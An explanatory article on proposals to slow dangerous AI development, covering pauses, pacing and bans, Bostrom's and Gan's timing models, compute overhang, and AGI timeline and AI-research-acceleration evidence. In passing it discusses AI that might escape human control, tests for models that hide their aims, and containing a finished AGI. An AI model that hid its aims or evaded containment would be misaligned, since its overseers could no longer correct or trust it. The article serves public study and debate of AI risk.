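# Strategies for slowing dangerous AI development, and whether they can work in the time available

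## What slowing dangerous AI development means

Slowing dangerous AI development means delaying the arrival of AI systems that could do catastrophic harm. The usual aim is "to allow more time for safety research and governance frameworks", in the words of *Slowing Down AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate. The proposed methods range from one company holding back a model to a treaty between great powers, and people who agree that AI is moving too fast often reject each other's proposals.

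The worry behind these proposals is mostly about control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and making such systems safe takes time. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if developers build each generation of AI before they have learned to make it safe, humanity may not survive.

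### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental work, including accounting, programming and history. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) uses AGI to mean systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a much higher bar than matching a capable professional. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different things.

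An agentic AI, or AI agent, pursues goals over many steps, planning and acting with little supervision. An agent organising a conference would find a hall, write to the speakers, pay the deposit and look for a replacement if someone dropped out. Non-agentic AI makes predictions, answers questions or performs a bounded task without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Examples include a program that estimates a protein's shape from its chemical sequence and one that translates a letter.

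Human agency is people's capacity and freedom to form ambitious aims and carry them out. An engineer who leaves a safe job to try out an idea is exercising it. Ambitious people build AI, so anything that reduced human agency in general would probably slow AI development along with other ambitious work.

### What AI progress draws on

Developers make a modern AI system by training it, which means running an enormous calculation that adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its outputs. They need chips and electricity to run the calculation, data for the system to learn from, researchers with their own or borrowed ideas, and money for all of it. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations.

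Compute has grown fastest in the public record. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks these trends, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49 per cent a year, based on data that start in 2023. Together, higher spending and better chips account for roughly all the growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), with spending contributing most of it. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about what a million American homes use.

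The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the field, credits AI progress to improved algorithms and larger, better datasets as well as compute, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute, matters a great deal to anyone who wants to slow AI, because it lets a developer with a fixed stock of chips keep advancing.

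Every strategy for slowing AI restricts one or more of these inputs, or makes the people who hold them less willing to use them. The choice of input also affects who slows down. In *Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a temporary ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would hold back the leaders and let the others catch up. More expensive compute would slow everyone about equally, and less sharing of ideas would mostly slow the followers.

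### Pauses, pacing, bans and selective slowing

A pause halts increases in AI capability for a set time or until some condition is met. Developers could still run and sell their existing systems.

Pacing lets capability rise, but more slowly than developers could manage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the word for a regime in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that it is safe.

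A permanent ban could cover only the most advanced AI or nearly all AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the American senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to make the most advanced AI illegal. Carlsmith objects that the broadest ban can leave no room for the safety research that the delay was meant to allow.

All of these can apply to AI as a whole or only to its dangerous kinds. A government might stop companies from training ever larger general-purpose systems without restricting hospital software that reads X-rays. Stein-Perlman, in the introduction to the *Slowing AI* series, calls "slowing AI" a poor name for the real goal, which is to slow risky work and gain time near the end, when systems are almost dangerous. By that standard, some ways of slowing AI would do harm. Selective slowing requires identifying the dangerous kinds in advance,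 and people who share the same fears disagree about which those are.

### From dismissal to endorsement

Before 2022, most people who feared advanced AI thought slowing it was hopeless or did not discuss it, and worked on making AI safe instead. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects the reasons they gave. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, warns that her account is one person's view from one part of a large community.

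Some people thought that somebody would build any feasible technology, whatever scruples policymakers had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described this view in 2014, apparently without sharing it. Others expected that restraint in the United States would give the lead to China or to a more reckless company, or that campaigning for restraint would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Nick Beckstead suggested in 2015 that early AI might reduce the total danger because it could help against other catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the risk, estimated that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five more would be able to. If so, restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger.

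Grace's answer, published in December 2022, begins with the complaint that people made huge efforts to overcome obstacles in technical safety but treated obstacles to slowing AI as reasons to stop discussing it. In Grace's account, they thought it worth trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine before anyone else built a bad one. When that proved hard, they dismissed the idea of persuading people not to build the bad one, because it would require coordinating many people. Grace doesn't claim that slowing AI is easier than technical safety, only that nobody had shown it to be harder. Grace is arguing that slowing AI deserves serious thought, and doesn't estimate how much delay any measure would bring. Grace tentatively favored intervening in the near term.

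The essay also counts a general fall in funding as slowing, along with moving people and money from risky projects to safer ones and halting a category of work until its safety is clear. Grace argues that such restraint is not unusual. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning have all advanced more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. These examples are persuasive evidence against the claim that valuable technologies always get built at full speed. They are a weaker guide to AI, since few of those technologies had so much money behind them and nobody had to stop them by a deadline.

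Grace then questions whether rivals really have to race. Take two sides, each of which owns ten units of value and can build a weapon for one unit. In an ordinary arms race a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does better by building whatever the other does. Now suppose that any building at all carries a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything both sides own. The average payoff to one side becomes:

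| | The rival builds | The rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold off | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to copy the rival. Building loses less if the rival builds (−6 against −10), and holding off is better if the rival holds off (0 against −1). With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and holding off is always better when it is above 90 per cent. In between, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. Carlsmith raises a harder problem, which is that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will build whatever the true payoffs are.

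Three months later the idea reached the general public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drafted the letter with advice from AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 1,100 people had signed within a week, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and 27,565 had signed by 5 May.

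The request covered only the largest training runs, though many people took it to be broader. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The Future of Life Institute suggested using a threshold on training compute to decide whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

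No government imposed the moratorium, and training runs kept growing. Some critics thought the letter asked for too little, and others thought it asked for too much. Yudkowsky wrote in the title of his response that pausing was not enough and "We Need to Shut it All Down". Amodei has since written that slowing made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and nobody could say how to use the extra months.

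By July 2025, slowing had become "a far more popular position" among people worried about AI than it was before Grace's essay, according to *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom and three pathways to slowing*. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reports.

### Lead time, coverage and durability

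Slowing dangerous AI development is hard, and proposals for doing it differ greatly in how much they could achieve. Three tests help to compare them.

Lead time is how long a strategy takes, after the decision to adopt it, to start slowing AI development. A strategy that needs thirty years to take effect is useless against a danger that arrives in ten.

Coverage is the share of routes to dangerous AI that a strategy affects. If a school bans phones but not smartwatches, pupils can still send messages. A rule against AI agents would have a similar gap if developers could reach dangerous AI through other systems. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* gives the related advice to apply a restriction at the layer of AI production that the risk comes from.

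Durability is how long a strategy works before people evade, overtake or abandon it. For example, a speed camera slows traffic until local drivers learn where it is and brake only near it.

The proposal in the 2023 letter scores unevenly. Its lead time was very short, since only a handful of companies could train such systems and they could have stopped within days of agreeing to. Its coverage was partial because researchers could have kept looking for better methods, which can let a later system match GPT-4 on less compute and so fall under a threshold set in 2023. Its durability was six months by design, or less if one company had pulled out. A law or treaty that bound every developer and had inspectors to enforce it would do much better on coverage and probably on durability, but governments might need years to negotiate it.

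## What a delay buys and what it costs

Even a delay that starts promptly, covers every developer and lasts for years does not improve safety by itself. Someone has to use the extra time to make AI safer, and in the meantime everyone goes without whatever benefits a safe and powerful AI would have brought.

### How extra time could lower the risk

Most people who want a delay want it for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Many steps in this research have to wait for earlier results, so hiring ten times as many researchers would not fit ten years of work into one. For example, one group might devise a test for whether a model hides its aims, another might then find cases where the test fails, and whoever builds the next model would start with a better test.

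Institutions need time too. Before a regulator can license powerful models, it has to hire people who understand them, write standards and learn from the first few licences which standards don't work. Carlsmith warns that a delay may help this kind of preparation less reliably than it helps technical research. It is hard to tell when a society is ready, and although technical knowledge seldom gets worse, the political situation can deteriorate during a pause, for instance if a few people gain more control over AI.

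Slower progress also makes it more likely that something will go visibly wrong while AI is still weak enough for people to recover. Stein-Perlman thinks such warning signs would mostly help, though some may have no effect. Researchers showed that AI software for discovering drugs could also design poisons, but Stein-Perlman knew of nothing that changed as a result, even though the finding seemed well suited to alarming people about misuse. Some events could even speed up AI development by persuading companies and governments that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous.

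### Restraint, safety progress and risk evaluation

Carlsmith names three abilities needed to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A developer that could pause but had no way of measuring risk would not know when to pause. One that paused in time but learned nothing about safety during the pause would face the same danger on restarting.

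Carlsmith first asks whether delay would be worthwhile in an ideal world where everyone complies, development stops and restarts on good evidence, and nothing else goes wrong. Even there, people would die while they waited. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which loss one counts. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would easily meet that threshold if the starting risk were moderately high, but is less sure about decades.

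The same arithmetic counts against some advocates of restraint. Carlsmith criticises those who would stop AI over a risk of 1 per cent without asking how fast the risk was falling, and those who would restart only with something like a formal proof of safety. Binder, working with an earlier model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), was similarly surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

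Carlsmith is most hopeful about rules within one country. A regulator can stop a company without building any AI, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without making them. There is no neutral authority between countries, so enforcing restraint may mean merging development into a single project or relying on one country's military dominance, and Carlsmith fears the abuse of either. Restraint could also do harm if democracies slowed down and authoritarian states did not, or if a clumsy campaign provoked a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still wants people to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can stop if stronger evidence of danger arrives.

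### Early months and late months

Stein-Perlman wants the extra time to come shortly before dangerous models are built, because researchers could then study very similar models and use them to help with the research. Companies and governments would also see more clearly what they faced. If campaigners persuaded companies to spend less on compute this year, but the companies then raised their spending faster later on, the campaign would have gained time early and lost it near the end, when it is more useful. Persuading companies to publish less of their research would slow AI in both periods.

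*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a more detailed version of the idea. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can only work on its precursors. Once a developer has a system ready to launch, researchers can study that system under controlled conditions and use it for safety research. Bostrom supposes that this would bring weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very little after that. In this model, the best pause usually starts right after AGI becomes possible and lasts for months or a few years.

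In several of Bostrom's scenarios, hurrying towards AGI is even worthwhile, because it brings that productive period sooner. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Stein-Perlman opposes hurrying, because going faster now generally uses up time without adding any near the end. Bostrom's plan also requires somebody to stop when continuing is most tempting. Stein-Perlman concedes that slowing down may be harder by then, with more money at stake and more momentum behind the work, though greater awareness of the danger would help.

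### State hazard and step hazard

Another drawback of a late pause is that the developer has a very capable system throughout it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that combines this danger and the value of safety research in one equation. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built it to study how long rival countries could sustain an agreement, but its core describes a single developer. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

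Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it mounts up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it mounts up with each gain in capability. Somebody on a ladder likewise runs one risk for every minute spent up there and another for every rung climbed. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Safety knowledge shrinks both hazards:

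hazard = (h + k × v) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, v is the speed at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause, v is zero, so step hazard stops. State hazard continues while capability is frozen, but it falls as researchers learn more about safety.

If the hazard is 1 per cent a month for a year, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 per cent. This is slightly below 12 per cent because the risk in later months applies only if the world has got through the earlier ones. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 units to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e<sup>−1.03</sup>, or about 0.36. A hazard of 1 per cent a month then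 falls to 0.36 per cent, and a year at that level carries a risk of about 4 per cent.

Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions. Gan takes two figures for the chance of catastrophe, 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict regulation, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the rate of safety learning so that a twelve-month pause, with compute held constant, lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The multiplier of 0.36 follows from that choice, so it is not evidence that a real year of research would help that much.

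The model is more useful for showing which assumptions the argument about late time depends on. Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months of the takeoff period, and half of the total is state hazard. If the two kinds of hazard are equally large throughout, state hazard averages about 1.2 per cent a month for the first 15 months and about 17 per cent a month for the last three. A month of waiting would then be some 15 times as dangerous in the last three months as before. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. Under these assumptions, it is better to pause early, before the danger has built up, which is the opposite of what Stein-Perlman and Bostrom recommend.

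They could still be right. Gan's equation allows safety research to become more productive as models improve, and a steep enough rise in productivity would favour a late pause. Good containment would also favour one, since state hazard comes from having a model in use and Bostrom's pause happens before general deployment. Whether late months are worth more therefore depends partly on how safely a developer could contain a finished AGI while studying it.

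In Gan's model, more compute is a poor substitute for time. A developer starts with 5 per cent of its compute on safety research, and quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Even if the developer also moved all its capability research compute, half of its total, to safety, it would learn only slightly more than twice as fast as at the start.

### What people alive now would lose

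Bostrom is mainly concerned with the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

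The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and 1,400 years with it if it doesn't kill them. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching now lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

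Few people propose never building it, though, and allowing for delay changes the answer a great deal. Bostrom next supposes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk each year. People should wait until another year of safety work would no longer save more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. If p is the risk at the start, r the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the best waiting time is

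t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives the following waits.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
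| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, long waits before launch make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If safety work is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best wait, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life, while expecting a better life after the launch shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would launch sooner. In a preface to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

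The length of the wait depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which Carlsmith considers far too high. With Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of the eight months in the table. Carlsmith's figure is better for short delays because it is close to the share of people who actually die in a year. Bostrom's constant rate gets the average remaining lifetime right by assuming too many deaths in the first years.

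A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. Bostrom wrote in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counting only the living was not the view he would endorse all things considered. In 2003 he argued that, if everyone who might ever live counts, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

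Matthew Barnett challenges the appeal to future generations as a reason to delay AI. In what he calls the standard case for delay, an existential catastrophe would destroy almost all the value the future could hold, while faster progress would only bring that future forward a little. Even a slight reduction in the risk of catastrophe would therefore outweigh nearly any loss to people alive today. Barnett objects that this reasoning suits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid would leave no civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build one of their own, perhaps full of conscious beings with good lives. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, would need a reason to think the AIs' civilisation worth less. Barnett finds that advocates of delay seldom give one, and suspects that they simply prefer their own species.

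Some supporters of delay readily admit that they value the survival of human civilisation and see no need to derive that from utilitarianism. Others reply that AIs would probably not care about the things humans care about, so an AI-controlled future would be worse by human standards. Barnett answers that this assumes what is in dispute, and that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. But that ignorance is a reason to wait, because people who hold back can still hand the future over to AIs once they know more about them, while extinction is irreversible.

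Barnett's argument weakens the case for delay more when the risk is tiny than when it is large. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. Considering only those people's interests, he thinks delay is rational for someone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50 per cent, and that someone who puts it below about 15 per cent has more reason to want AI sooner.

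### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or ideas that builds up during a slowdown and allows a jump when the slowdown ends. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a company that would increase its training compute tenfold every year, but a rule limits it to doubling. After two years, its compute has grown fourfold instead of a hundredfold. If the rule then lapses, the company could scale up as much as 25-fold to catch up, provided it can get the chips and money quickly.

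*We're Not Ready*, an essay on proposals to pause AI, describes a particularly bad case in which a government temporarily bans large training runs but lets companies keep refining their existing models, improving their algorithms and adding hardware. When the ban ends, or somebody finds a way around it, progress could be far faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense. Bostrom adds that the world would have missed its chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

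Gan's assumptions show roughly how much of a delay an overhang could cancel. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the developer pauses, so it quadruples during a year's pause. Research then goes only twice as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If the pause came at the start of the takeoff period, the remaining work would take about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause would postpone the end by only about five months. Developers would still know more about safety at every later stage than without the pause, but this advantage would shrink as they sped up, and they would have less time in the last and most dangerous stage.

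The size of an overhang depends on what the slowdown leaves unrestricted. Limits on chip production or algorithm research would keep it smaller, and so would a fall in investment, which some people expect a pause to cause. How a pause ends also matters. Carlsmith prefers an arrangement in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new stage and continue to face such standards afterwards. This would prevent them from using a whole backlog of chips and ideas at once.

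### Time spent badly

Grace records the objection that a delay might also fail to make anyone safer, especially if it comes long before the dangerous systems do. Bostrom suggests that if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the dangers. Research might move to less scrupulous developers or, if the rules exempted national security, into military programmes that outsiders could not inspect.

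What the rules allow during the pause is just as important. Carlsmith would like AI systems to do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. That requires capable models and plenty of compute, which the broadest bans would remove. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, doubt that people of present-day intelligence can solve alignment, and recommend first finding ways to make humans smarter. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biology. Copying human brains into computers might eventually give faster results, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Since Carlsmith doubts that anyone could hold AI back for decades, using AI systems for the research seems more promising, if people can make them safe.

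Bostrom also worries about a pause that never ends. Whoever controls the launch of a superintelligence might intend to go ahead but postpone it each time the date arrived. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but the danger is greater if a single body has wide discretion over the timing.

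## How much time is left before AGI

To judge whether a strategy for slowing AI would take effect soon enough, a planner needs a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Because nobody knows the date, a good timeline spreads probability over many years. As of late 2026, published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they forecast different milestones.

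### What people are forecasting

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, divides progress toward superintelligence into milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. After that comes AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is much more than AGI requires.

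In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives one date for AI that matches the best AI researchers and a later one for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Patel also hosted the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a date for full automation.

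*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines the milestone differently, as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. Their answers assume that the milestone comes this century.

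| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI that matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
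| Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, summer | Superintelligence, if governments do not step in | About 2030 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts, spring | The same | Median of 2050 |

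An AI company could automate its own research in 2027 even if AI remains worse than good lawyers and film editors for many years after that. The early and late dates would then both be right. They conflict if automated research quickly produces AI that is better at everything else, which depends on whether progress speeds up once AI does the research.

People also disagree about how near AGI is today. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The writer Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A jagged system is very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Under the usual definition of AGI, poor performance on those tasks still counts against calling the system AGI.

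### Capability trends

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. At 14 points a year, the best score would have been about 168 by then and would have reached 174 about five months later.

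Nobody knows which score on Epoch AI's index corresponds to AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the AI should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the AI itself may finish much sooner. For example, an AI with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a programming job that would take an expert five hours.

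In January 2026, the longest recorded time horizon, meaning the length of task an AI can complete measured by how long it takes a person, was five hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast that month that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra (2026) had acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked far too cautious. A new model had reached about 12 hours, though METR had so few long tasks to test it on that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the leading models could do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

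If this trend continues, the horizon would grow from a week's work to a year's work in about 20 months, reaching that length in the summer of 2028. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour work week, and a 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings of 3.6 months each.

That date isn't very sensitive to the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is just over one doubling, so it would shift the summer of 2028 by about four months. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger human testers, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that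 might change the doubling time.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time task length doubles. The finding is therefore more a reason to discount some of the earlier growth in time horizons than to doubt the growth since.

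The more serious problem is that training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, because companies train models by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included work that depends on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so a horizon of one year on checkable tasks might still leave the most important part of research to people.

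### How much AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which in turn does further research. The best outside evidence that it has begun comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

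METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

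The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

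In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models.

These figures suggest that METR's work-week horizon overstates what AI can do inside a company. AI succeeds half the time on METR tasks that involve about 40 hours of work, but slightly less than half the time on OpenAI's own tasks that involve about three hours. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. But even a thirteenfold gap would close in about thirteen months if AI's ability at real research work also doubled every 3.6 months. Whether that ability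 is growing so quickly is one of the most important unknowns in estimating how much time is left.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal capability index had climbed at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

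A month later, however, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or he may have meant only that AI helps with the work. The October finding deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rests on measurements, but it is also older.

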